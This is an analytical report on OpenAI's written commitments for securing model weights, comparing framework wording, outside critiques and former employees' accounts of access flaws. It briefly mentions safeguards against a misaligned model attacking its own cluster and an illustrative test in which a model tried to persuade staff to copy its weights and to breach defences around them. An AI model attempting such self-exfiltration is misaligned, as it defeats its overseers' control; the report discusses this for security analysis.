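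The row on approval for access is the most surprising. Ten months after OpenAI said publicly that access to weights required several approvers, it wrote a policy for its most dangerous models under which additional approvals were only a possibility. The most likely explanation is imprecise drafting, since the sentence covers access to "all models" and it would make little sense to require several approvers for every model OpenAI has ever trained. There is no evidence that OpenAI relaxed the actual control, and it listed multi-party approval for weights again in 2026. Still, OpenAI promised to follow the policy as written, and it could drop the control and argue that it had complied.

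It is also unclear how binding Appendix C is as a whole. OpenAI introduces it as a set of illustrative examples, not a definitive list, but uses the word "require" in C.3. The framework's main table of thresholds also requires "security controls meeting High standard" and refers to C.3. On balance, the practices appear to be binding, though their details seem flexible.

### When the controls fall due

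For High capability, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misuse before OpenAI deploys a model, but it requires security controls while OpenAI is still developing it. Security controls are needed earlier because a thief can copy the model's weights as soon as the cluster saves them, whereas nobody can misuse the model through ChatGPT until OpenAI releases it.

OpenAI's testing schedule fits this less well, because the framework requires formal tests only before deployment. OpenAI can test an earlier copy if its forecasts suggest a severe risk, and it promises to start work on protections when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. But if a model reaches High capability halfway through a three-month training run and OpenAI tests it at the end, then for six weeks the weights have the required protection only if someone predicted the result. The beta's rule on repeated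 testing left a smaller gap. The current gap wouldn't matter if OpenAI always applied the C.3 practices to its entire research environment. It may well do so, but the framework doesn't require it.

The thresholds also trigger different combinations of protection:

- High capability in biology requires the security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before outside release.
- High capability in self-improvement requires only the security controls. OpenAI sets this threshold at a model that helps as much as giving every one of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.
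- High capability in cybersecurity requires both of the protections that biology does, and also safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues harmful actions on its own, if OpenAI uses it widely inside the company.

The extra requirement for cybersecurity matters for theft because a model with these skills could attack the cluster it runs on. The suggested safeguards include limiting the model's internet access and credentials, and recording its actions in a log that nobody can edit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, notes that cybersecurity is the only area that triggers this kind of safeguard and expresses moderate concern about where OpenAI set the thresholds. That concern applies to security too, because the stricter controls don't become mandatory if a threshold is too high or the tests miss a capability.

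For Critical capability, OpenAI must have protections in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. But version 2 contains no Critical security standard. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified one, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* classified Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model and still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the company's framework. OpenAI had described stricter controls for Astra in blog posts by then, but the framework still had no Critical security standard.

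### What the marginal-risk clause permits

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own in that area, because safeguards on one model prevent little harm if an attacker can use another company's. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to prove it.

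The clause refers to "safeguards", a word OpenAI uses elsewhere in the document to include security controls, so it probably covers the protection of weights. In that case the last condition could be very easy to meet. If a rival published the weights of a model with High capability in biology, the rival would have no weight security at all, so OpenAI could greatly weaken its own and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk is the stronger limit, though OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. The theft of OpenAI's weights would still matter after the rival's release if OpenAI's model were better, or dangerous in an area where the rival's was not.

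The requirement to acknowledge any change gives outsiders some protection. OpenAI can't use the clause quietly without breaking its own policy.

### The first models at High capability

OpenAI began announcing extra security before any model had officially reached High. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it described stronger safeguards and additional security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

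In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High for biology. Its system card, the safety document OpenAI publishes with each major model, briefly listed access control, hardened infrastructure, egress controls and monitoring as protections for the weights, along with teams working on detection, threat intelligence and insider risk. This list is more relevant to theft than C.3 is, because it refers to weights and outgoing traffic. But OpenAI didn't report on each of the C.3 practices, so readers can't confirm from the card that the company met its own standard.

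Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg in December 2025 that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI later wrote in the Frontier Governance Framework that its general practice had been to treat models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out.

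The precaution is sensible because tests can underestimate a model, but the new classification did not change the written security requirement. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for biology, and the framework requires the same C.3 security practices for a High rating in any area. The model was a more attractive target than its predecessors, since a thief could use it to break into other systems, but the framework has no stricter standard within High. OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, as High in cybersecurity. The written requirement therefore stayed the same from ChatGPT agent in July 2025 until Astra, even if OpenAI strengthened its controls in practice.

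### The security chapter of the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May 2026 and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new document defines risk more broadly than the Preparedness Framework does, and includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of human control over a model. It has no tiers for its fourth area, harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The top two tiers for cyberattacks closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels.

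In the security chapter, OpenAI says its programme protects weights, training data and customer data, and aligns with several ISO standards. OpenAI then lists protections under four headings, which follow the security appendix of the EU code.

The first heading, the protection of unreleased model weights, covers encryption, monitoring, logging and multi-party approval, along with access controls and inspections at the buildings that house the machines. Multi-party approval is listed here as an example of a control that protects weights, which is clearer than the "may" in C.3. OpenAI does not define "unreleased", which could mean models it has not launched or models whose weights it has not published. The first reading would leave out the weights of its current products, and the second would include almost everything that runs ChatGPT.

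OpenAI lets only authorised staff use interfaces to the weights, meaning the tools and services for working with them. It reviews this access regularly and limits its rate, a control the June 2024 post didn't list. OpenAI doesn't say what the limit is. For example, at a gigabyte per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes. At a megabyte per second, the copy would take eleven and a half days, giving the company much more time to detect it. The limit helps only if it applies to every route to the weights, and a researcher who can read the weight file directly from storage may not be using one of these interfaces.

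To counter insider threats, OpenAI screens employees and contractors, trains them regularly and monitors for unusual activity. It doesn't say what the screening involves, and a check of past employers would find much less than a government security clearance investigation. OpenAI also lists the rule that models run in sandboxes with restricted egress under insider threats. It may regard a model as a possible insider, or it may want to stop employees from using a model's code to send data out.

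The last heading covers testing: red teams, penetration tests, scans for known flaws, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accountant examines whether controls worked over a period of months.

Unlike the Preparedness Framework's requirements, the chapter's controls do not depend on a threshold, so OpenAI presents them as its normal practice for frontier models and not as a response to High capability. But the chapter lists the same controls for top-tier models as for bottom-tier ones, so they don't get stricter as models become more dangerous. The list is "non-exhaustive", so OpenAI can add protections without editing it.

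### Revisions since September 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of either framework by mid-November 2026. On 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework and that it would "evolve" the document to bring its new safeguards together, but it gave no date. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, gives early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to continue. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the guidelines.

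OpenAI's security controls have changed faster than its policy. In August, OpenAI said it was adding stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models. It also said it required its "strictest level" of security for work involving Astra or cyber models, which implies a scale of security levels, but neither framework contains one. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline training environments, and by 18 November OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had cut entire research clusters off from the internet. Both measures go well beyond C.3.

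OpenAI promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but that promise doesn't require it to change or publish anything. It also promised to publish any material update to the Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days, with a log of the changes and the reasons for them.

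## How specific and checkable are these statements?

If one of OpenAI's claims about its security were false, most readers would have no way to notice. A few would give themselves away. Five questions help to sort them:

1. Does the claim name the asset and the systems it covers? "We protect model weights" leaves open whether that includes the copies researchers make for experiments.
2. Does OpenAI say that it must do something, or only that it may?
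3. Does the claim give a number or a threshold, such as how long access lasts before it expires?
4. Does it state its exceptions? Silence on this point rarely means that there are none.
5. Could somebody outside the company verify the claim, or find out that it was false?

Some sentences fail all five. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that as it expanded its buildings and equipment it would use "advanced access controls, comprehensive security monitoring, cryptographic protections, and defense in depth". A company with only badge readers, cameras and encrypted disks could truthfully say the same, as could a very well defended one.

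### Eleven claims compared

The table applies the questions to claims from the two 2024 posts, both versions of the Preparedness Framework, and the Frontier Governance Framework. The ratings cover only the wording, because a vague sentence may describe an excellent control.

| Claim | Document | Asset and systems named | Must or may | Number | Exceptions | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
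| OpenAI hardens its security by the time a model reaches high risk | Beta, 2023 | Network and computing controls | "Will", through steps it "might" take | High, on a four-grade scale | None stated | Only the risk grade |
| Weights stay encrypted until they reach the GPU | May 2024 post | Weights and GPUs | A goal | None | Warns that the hardware may have flaws | No |
| Access to weight storage needs multi-party approval | June 2024 post | Weights in research storage | "Require", in a list introduced by "may include" | None | Allowed in general, none described | No |
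| Access to sensitive resources expires | June 2024 post | Sensitive resources, including weight storage | Stated as fact | Period not given | Renewal, plus the general allowance | No |
| OpenAI blocks outgoing traffic except to approved destinations | June 2024 post | Research environment | Stated as fact | None | Allowed in general, none described | Only if an incident exposes a gap |
| An outside consultancy tested the defences | June 2024 post | Research environment | Stated as fact | No date or count of findings | Scope not given | Not without the firm's name |
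| OpenAI strictly limits access to High capability models | Version 2, 2025 | All models, High ones especially | "Must", but extra approvals "may" apply | None for access | Probably the marginal-risk clause | No |
| Outside auditors check the controls, and OpenAI summarises the findings publicly | Version 2, 2025 | "Security controls" | "Will require" | "Regularly" and "periodically" | None stated | Partly: anyone can look for a summary |
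| Encryption, logging and multi-party approval protect unreleased weights | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Unreleased weights, no systems | Stated as fact | None | None stated | Not from public information |
| OpenAI limits the rate of access through interfaces to weights | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Interfaces to unreleased weights | Stated as fact, but it "may" log new grants | Limit not given | None stated | Not from public information |
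| OpenAI publishes material changes to the document within 30 days | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | The document itself | "Will" | 30 days | Changes it considers immaterial | Yes, by comparing copies |

The most specific and checkable claim is about publishing a document, which doesn't protect anything by itself. None of the claims about preventing theft includes a number. Most of the numbers in the security chapter of the Frontier Governance Framework are parts of the names of standards, and one of the others is a misprint. OpenAI says it maintains "27/7/365" incident response.

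OpenAI has shown that it can write a measurable security claim. The beta includes a sample scorecard, with results OpenAI labelled as purely illustrative, to show how it might report on a model. In one sample test, the model tried to persuade employees to copy GPT's weights to a new location and persuaded nobody. In another, it tried to break through the layers of defence around its own weights and had a 0% success rate. Readers could learn a lot from real results in that form, and a later failure could contradict them. OpenAI left the sample scorecard out of version 2.

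Small hedges matter because readers tend to drop them. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that its protections for weights "may include" certain measures, but Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, a trade-press summary, replaced this with "These measures include". The beta has a similar hedge in its promise of hardened security, which OpenAI defined as setting up controls "designed to help prevent" exploitation and theft. A control could meet that definition and still fail to prevent a theft.

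Absolute wording can also mislead. In its undated statement on partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI wrote that "No individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval". The commitment is unqualified, but OpenAI doesn't specify who gives the approval, so one employee clicking a button would satisfy it.

### Multi-party approval for weight storage

OpenAI's most important claim about preventing theft by its own staff is probably this one, from June 2024: "Access grants to research storage accounts containing sensitive model weights require multi-party approvals."

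Read literally, the rule covers only weights in the research environment's storage accounts. It doesn't cover the copies in GPU memory during training or on the machines that answer ChatGPT's users. It also applies only to "sensitive" weights, and OpenAI does not say whether these include checkpoints saved partway through training. The 2026 wording, "unreleased model weights", isn't limited to storage, but "unreleased" is ambiguous too.

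The rule also governs new grants of access and doesn't specify how many people already have standing access, for example to administer or repair the storage service. If only five people do, the rule controls nearly all access to the weights, but if five hundred do, it mostly affects newcomers. The 2026 job listing for a manager to replace "broad standing privilege" suggests that more than a few people had standing access to some systems, though not necessarily to this one.

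OpenAI does not say how many approvers there are or who they are, and both affect how many bad requests get through. Suppose, for illustration, that a busy approver accepts 30% of bad requests. Two approvers who decide independently would then let through 9%, and three would let through 2.7%. But if the second approver simply follows the first, or both report to the manager who wants the work done quickly, two approvers are hardly better than one.

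OpenAI also doesn't say whether the exceptions it allows elsewhere in the post apply to weights.

It is also hard to imagine public evidence that would prove the claim false. If a researcher took a copy of a model without permission, OpenAI could reply that she had standing access, copied it from a training machine, or was working under an emergency exception. The claim would still be true in each case, so the public can take little assurance from it, however well the rule works in practice.

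An auditor with access to the records could verify the access controls by listing every account that read the weight storage over six months, matching each one to a valid grant, and checking that each grant had the required number of different approvers. Any account that failed either check would be an exception or a breach. OpenAI's 2024 posts and its two frameworks contain no results from such an audit.

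A checkable version of the claim can be short. With invented figures, it might read: "On 1 January, fewer than 60 people could read the weights of our unreleased models without making a new request. Everyone else needed two approvals, one from outside their team. The rule covers every copy except those on the machines that serve customers." A former employee would know whether statements like these were roughly right, and an auditor could sign them.

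### What outside reviewers made of the wording

The critique of version 2 that questioned its cybersecurity threshold also covers the security appendix. Its author thinks the directions are fine but that nobody can judge a company's security from principles such as "Zero Trust" and least privilege. He wanted OpenAI to make its audits public, or at least to say that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed. He also wanted a record of past incidents, a list of the attackers OpenAI expects to withstand, and more ambitious aims, such as making it very hard even for staff to download the weights.

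In the beta, OpenAI said that independent third parties "will" audit its risk evaluations and the related safety measures. In version 2, it said it would work with outside evaluators if it decided that a deployment warranted this. The new wording is clearly weaker, but the critic considers it more honest because, he says, OpenAI ignored the original promise. If he is right, the firmer wording was a worse guide to what OpenAI would do, and counting the "musts" in a document has limited value.

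Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger (thezvi), objected in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a company building models this strong should already have most of the listed security controls, before there is a model to steal. The security appendix doesn't make clear whether OpenAI already applied these controls everywhere. If it did, requiring them for High capability added little, and if it didn't, readers cannot tell which ones were missing. Mowshowitz also warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's log of changes, which he called incomplete.

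*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic reading of version 2 of the framework. It examines what the framework allows, encourages, requests or demands of OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Its method comes from the study of how objects shape behaviour and grades how strongly something pushes people towards or away from an action. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents it.

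According to one analysis, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes requests but no demands. Leadership can overrule its advisers and sets the budget for the work, and nothing obliges the board to step in. The only thing the framework strictly rules out is the advisory group blocking a decision by declining to take part, which favours leadership. The analysis concluded that the framework guarantees no practice for reducing risk.

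Coggins and colleagues' finding about who decides is sound, and anyone can confirm it from the text. Their conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it depends partly on their strict definition of a demand as something nobody can work around. They note that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but by that standard almost no company policy guarantees anything. Their claim that the chief executive co-leads the Safety and Security Committee, which cites its launch in May 2024, was also out of date, since he left the committee that September. They examined risk evaluations and release decisions but did not assess the security appendix practice by practice. Their argument still applies to the appendix, because the people who can overrule advice about a release can also accept a gap in security.

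The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, is one of two organisations that grade AI companies against each other. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence the institute had gathered up to 3 June 2026. The experts weighted the 37 indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. OpenAI got a C overall, down from C+ in the previous edition, and a C+ for its safety frameworks. Anthropic got a C+ overall and a B- for its safety frameworks. The index recommended, among other things, that OpenAI end leadership's power to override the advisory group and make the framework's thresholds measurable and enforceable from outside.

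None of this is a grade for security, because no indicator is specifically about protecting weights or research clusters. A reviewer could still have considered that under "risk treatment". The cut-off came six days after OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and about five weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Some indicators, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey, have little to do with safety practice.

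SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how companies manage AI risk, examines their commitments more closely. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, OpenAI scored 33%, just behind Anthropic at 35% and well ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%, and no company was rated better than "weak". Security isn't one of these four categories either, so neither ranking covers how well OpenAI guards its weights.

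### The case for saying less

Some secrecy is justified, including OpenAI's silence about its detection controls. If the company announced that copying more than 50 gigabytes in a day triggers an alert, a thief would stay under that limit. If it named the people who approve access to weights, attackers would target them first with bribes and fake login pages.

Specific statements also go out of date. Parts of the June 2024 design are outdated because OpenAI has since used several clouds and offline clusters. If the company had written that design into a binding policy, its engineers would have had to amend the policy before they could improve on the design.

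Lawyers have reason to prefer "may", because one missed quarterly review would make a precise public statement false. That explains much of the drafting but is a weak justification for it, since customers would want to know about a missed review.

Publishing a figure can also distort behaviour. A company that reports how many people can read its weights might lower the number by having researchers work through shared program accounts, which would make access harder to trace. To prevent this, the figure would have to count programs as well as people.

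These arguments support withholding some facts, but they don't explain OpenAI's choices. In the June post, OpenAI named its cloud provider, its login service, the software that runs its containers and the tool that isolates risky jobs. A hacker can look up known flaws in each of these. OpenAI withheld the number of people with access to weights, which would help a hacker much less. But it published its 30-minute target for raising an alert, which a thief could plan around.

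Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle from the 1880s that a system should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle doesn't fully apply to burglar alarms, which work better when burglars don't know where they are. It does apply to approval rules, since a rule that two people must agree is no easier to break once everybody knows it exists. OpenAI wrote in its May 2024 post that security is best approached "with transparency", and it could publish its approval rules without revealing details of its alarms.

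### What OpenAI could publish cheaply

Facts about how a control catches a thief mostly help the thief. Facts about how widely a control applies, or how it performed last year, mostly help everyone else. Several of that second kind would cost little:

- The number of people and programs that can read the weights of OpenAI's most capable unreleased model without a new request. A range such as "50 to 100", published six months late, would be enough. Foreign intelligence services can already learn from professional networking sites who works on OpenAI's models. The main cost might be embarrassment.
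- The approval rule itself: how many approvers it takes, and whether one of them must come from outside the requester's team.
- Whether the rule covers copies on training machines and on the machines that serve customers. Yes or no would do.
- The share of access requests that approvers refuse. A rate near zero over thousands of requests would suggest that they approve without reading, though it could also mean that staff have learned not to ask for things they don't need.
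- The number of exceptions currently open, and the age of the oldest. A temporary exception that is three years old has become the rule.
- For each outside audit or penetration test, the firm, the dates, the systems it covered, and how many serious problems it found and OpenAI fixed. OpenAI could wait until it had made the repairs.

The last of these should be the easiest, because OpenAI has already promised much of it. In version 2, OpenAI committed to publishing summaries of its audit findings, repairs and "key metrics" for High capability models. It did not say how often, so readers can't tell whether a missing summary is late. The framework also lets OpenAI redact what it publishes about its safeguards to protect safety or intellectual property. It could remove the technical details of each weakness and still publish the counts.

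## What did former staff say about security inside OpenAI?

William Saunders, who testified to the US Senate, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, have spoken about security at the company under their own names. Both left before OpenAI published its June 2024 post on research infrastructure. OpenAI disputes much of what Aschenbrenner said. An unnamed former researcher gave a more technical account to a firm that advises the US government.

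### Could staff have taken GPT-4?

William Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI as a member of technical staff, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said there had been "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" get around access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

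OpenAI had several hundred employees for most of that time, so he was describing a large share of its technical staff. He was also describing broken controls rather than generous permissions. A company whose loose policy lets hundreds of people read its weights at least knows who they are, but if hundreds of people can get around the policy, the list of authorised users is little help in working out who could have read them.

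He did not claim that anyone had taken a model, or explain what the flaws were, how he knew about them, or whether OpenAI fixed them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, so at least part of the exposure fell between then and his departure. An engineer in his position could easily have learned of an open route to the weights by finding it or reading about it on Slack. He was less well placed to know whether the security team was monitoring that route. His claim is therefore stronger evidence that engineers could reach the weights than that they could take them undetected.

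Saunders had reasons to be careful, since he gave his name and lying to a congressional committee can be a crime. He was also asking Congress to require outside testing and protect whistleblowers, and he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions by itself. He predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, but said that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

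*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, relays a similar account from a former OpenAI researcher. He told Harris and Harris about several critical vulnerabilities, two of which the report describes. The first could give users access to the weights of OpenAI's most valuable model, though asterisks replace most of its description in the public copy. The second, by his assessment, would have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers undetected.

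Together, the flaws would have defeated most of the layers described earlier. An employee could have used the access flaw to open the weights, presumably without anyone's approval, and the copying flaw to take them out without setting off an alarm. The researcher said OpenAI's red teamers had found the copying flaw and recorded it in internal documents and on Slack. Security teams and management knew about both flaws, he said, but left them unfixed for months. He never learned whether OpenAI fixed them.

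Harris and Harris don't name their source, who could be Saunders himself. Their report would be good corroboration for Saunders if the source were someone else, but until that is known, the two accounts count as one witness. Saunders and Aschenbrenner might not be fully independent witnesses either. Saunders's testimony suggests that he worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Aschenbrenner was on that team too, so they may have heard the same things from colleagues.

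Harris and Harris also argue that the US government should prepare for a national AI project with much stricter security, and evidence of weak security at the laboratories supports their argument. Some of their claims are less specific than their account of the two flaws. They wrote that, according to insiders, state hackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, but they gave no laboratory, date or case that anyone could check. A former OpenAI researcher told them his guess was that the company's leaders understood the danger of Chinese spying but didn't care, because the government would never punish them for bad security.

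Several researchers did say that security at the leading laboratories had improved somewhat over the previous year, though not enough to withstand a hostile state.

### Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's newly formed Superalignment team in 2023 and stayed for less than a year. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report, describes him as a technical program manager. He could see how freely colleagues shared information and how managers reacted when he asked for stricter rules, but he wasn't a security engineer and doesn't claim to have tested any system.

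Leopold Aschenbrenner gave his fullest account in June 2024, in a podcast interview with his friend Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023, he said, he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later there was a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He said the board then pressed the leadership about security, the leadership was unhappy with him, and HR gave him an official warning. According to him, someone in HR told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

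OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he raised but disagreed with many of his claims. According to CryptoSlate, she also rejected his description of OpenAI's security, "notably this incident", which she said the company had "addressed and shared with our board before he joined".

Bourgeois was replying to a question about the 2023 forum breach, which may not be the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The Star reported that he sent the board a memo after the breach, which happened early that year and which OpenAI disclosed to its staff in April. But Aschenbrenner has said he wrote the memo before the incident, and according to Bourgeois, OpenAI had dealt with the breach before he joined. Patel later added a footnote to the transcript saying that an item once linked at that point was not the incident Aschenbrenner had in mind. Either there was another serious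 incident later in 2023, or Aschenbrenner has the order wrong. If there was another incident, Bourgeois's reply was accurate about the forum breach but didn't address his complaint.

### The reason for his dismissal

OpenAI told employees that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that he had allegedly leaked to journalists. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He called such sharing normal at OpenAI at the time. He says that when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought that was already public because OpenAI had announced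 a four-year plan for the Superalignment team.

He says OpenAI's other grounds for firing him were that he had not been forthcoming about who received the document and that he had discussed policy with outsiders. He also says the company told him it was firing him rather than warning him because he already had a warning over the memo.

Bourgeois said that Aschenbrenner's concerns "did not lead to his separation". The two accounts are partly compatible, since OpenAI could have decided that the document was a leak, treated the earlier warning as an aggravating factor, and still believed that the security concerns were not the cause. From Aschenbrenner's perspective, he lost his job because of the memo. OpenAI presumably has the notes of his dismissal meeting, which might settle the question.

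So far, the warning and the words used at the meeting rest mainly on his account. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, published the same week as the interview, reported that OpenAI had not responded to a request for comment. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz reminded readers that they had heard only one side. Directors who served in 2023 could say whether the memo reached them. One of them, Helen Toner, testified at the same Senate hearing as Saunders (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*).

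Former colleagues have given mixed reports of him. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, interviewed some who found him arrogant or abrasive, and he has said he was not always diplomatic about security. Multiple researchers also told her that at a holiday party he revealed to the head of another company how many AI chips OpenAI had, and two said they overheard it. Both men deny it, and it was not the reason for his dismissal. If it happened, it would weaken his standing as a critic of OpenAI's security but would not make his criticisms less valid.

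### "The security of a startup"

Aschenbrenner has published much more about AI laboratories in general than about OpenAI. In June 2024 he released Situational Awareness, a series of essays arguing that AI would soon be decisive for national power, and launched an investment fund based on the same view. In the chapter on security, he wrote that thousands of people across the laboratories had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or limits on sharing information between teams. He also wrote that staff kept sensitive material on easily hacked online services and talked about their work at parties. He thought only dozens of people at a laboratory needed the details of any one breakthrough.

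Aschenbrenner thought the urgent problem was protecting the methods for building later models, whereas OpenAI puts unreleased weights first. He thought that stealing GPT-4's weights would not help China much. Most of the controls in OpenAI's post restrict files and machines, and would do little to stop an expert from explaining a method in conversation.

Much of his evidence comes from Google. He argued that Google probably had the best security of any AI lab, but that its DeepMind unit had placed itself at the lowest of its own security levels, and that a Google engineer had copied secret code by pasting it into a notes app and saving it as PDFs. He concluded that theft would be extremely easy at other labs. That inference is reasonable, but it isn't based on observing OpenAI's systems, so it is weaker evidence than his account of the memo.

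He said managers at OpenAI told him that security was the company's number one priority, but that when it came to spending serious resources or accepting trade-offs, "security was not prioritized". Saunders used almost the same words to the Senate. In Gladstone's report, former insiders at several laboratories blamed a culture that favours speed.

Aschenbrenner's explanation for this is that competition discourages strict security, even when nobody is careless. If strict security slowed research by 10%, for example, a company that accepted the delay alone would fall behind its rivals. It would therefore have a reason to refuse, even though the United States would be better off if every laboratory accepted the same delay. If he is right, one company's good intentions won't be enough. He concluded that only the government could organise protection against a determined state. He wanted research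 staff to work in rooms built for classified material, and several people to approve any code before it runs.

Nationality complicates vetting. Harris and Harris want intensive vetting, including of researchers with family in China, because Chinese intelligence pressures people through their relatives. The Star noted that federal and Californian law bars OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said the company needed the best minds and had to work out how to handle the risks. Approval rules and network limits avoid part of this problem because they restrict every employee equally, and they work just as well against a thief nobody would have suspected.

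### The accounts and the June 2024 post

OpenAI published its post on 5 June 2024, the day after Aschenbrenner's interview appeared. OpenAI had already promised further details on 21 May, so the post was probably not a reply to him. The table compares the controls OpenAI described in those weeks with what former staff reported.

| Control, as OpenAI described it | What former staff reported | How they compare |
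|---|---|---|
| Several people must approve access to stored weights | Saunders: hundreds of engineers could get around access controls. Harris and Harris: a flaw could give users access to the weights | They conflict if the flaws were still open in June 2024 |
| OpenAI blocks outgoing traffic except to approved destinations | Harris and Harris: any employee could have moved weights off the servers | They conflict if the flaw was still open |
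| Undisclosed controls detect suspicious activity | Harris and Harris: the researcher thought the copying would go undetected | He may not have known about every control |
| Red teams test the research environment | Harris and Harris: red teamers found the copying flaw, which stayed open for months | They agree. OpenAI did not say how quickly it fixes what testers find |
| Staff see valuable algorithmic secrets only if they need to | Situational Awareness: laboratories hardly divide up their secrets | They conflict, if his general picture fits OpenAI |
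| Access to sensitive resources expires | No account | Nothing to compare |

The row on red teams is the most useful because it contains no contradiction. OpenAI could truthfully say it tested its defences while a serious flaw the testers had found remained open. A claim about testing is much more informative if it includes how long repairs take.

For the other rows, the dates allow several explanations. Each would leave different evidence:

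- **OpenAI had repaired the flaws.** Its internal tickets for them would have closing dates before 5 June 2024, and a tester who tried the same routes afterwards would have failed.
- **OpenAI had the rules but staff did not follow them.** The storage logs would contain accounts that read the weights with no matching approval, or with an emergency exception that nobody had closed.
- **Staff followed the rules, but the software had holes.** The approval records could look perfect, because a person who exploits a hole never makes a request. Only the tickets or a fresh attempt to break in would expose the problem.
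- **Former staff overstated the danger.** A test from the period would have found that some other control blocked the theft.

OpenAI could probably find the day on which each network or permission rule took effect, because it defines its infrastructure in code and such systems normally keep a history of every change. It could give those dates to an outside auditor without publishing any technical detail. Harris and Harris don't date the flaws their source described, so the order of events in his account is unclear.

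The most likely explanation seems to be that OpenAI fixed some of the problems but not others. Gladstone's interviewees reported some improvement by April 2025, and the 2026 Reuters report and the job listing for an access manager suggest that OpenAI had tightened some access but not all of it. Will DePue, who left in April 2026, made the same complaint about speed but didn't describe a specific control that could be compared with the June post.

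### The terms on which staff could speak

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement that included a promise not to criticise the company. If they refused, its documents allowed it to take back their vested equity, meaning the share in the company's value that they had already earned as part of their pay. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, had said he gave up his equity so that the agreement would not bind him.

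Aschenbrenner's case was slightly different because OpenAI fired him just before his equity would have started to vest. He says the company still offered it to him, that it was worth close to a million dollars, and that he turned it down because he did not want to sign.

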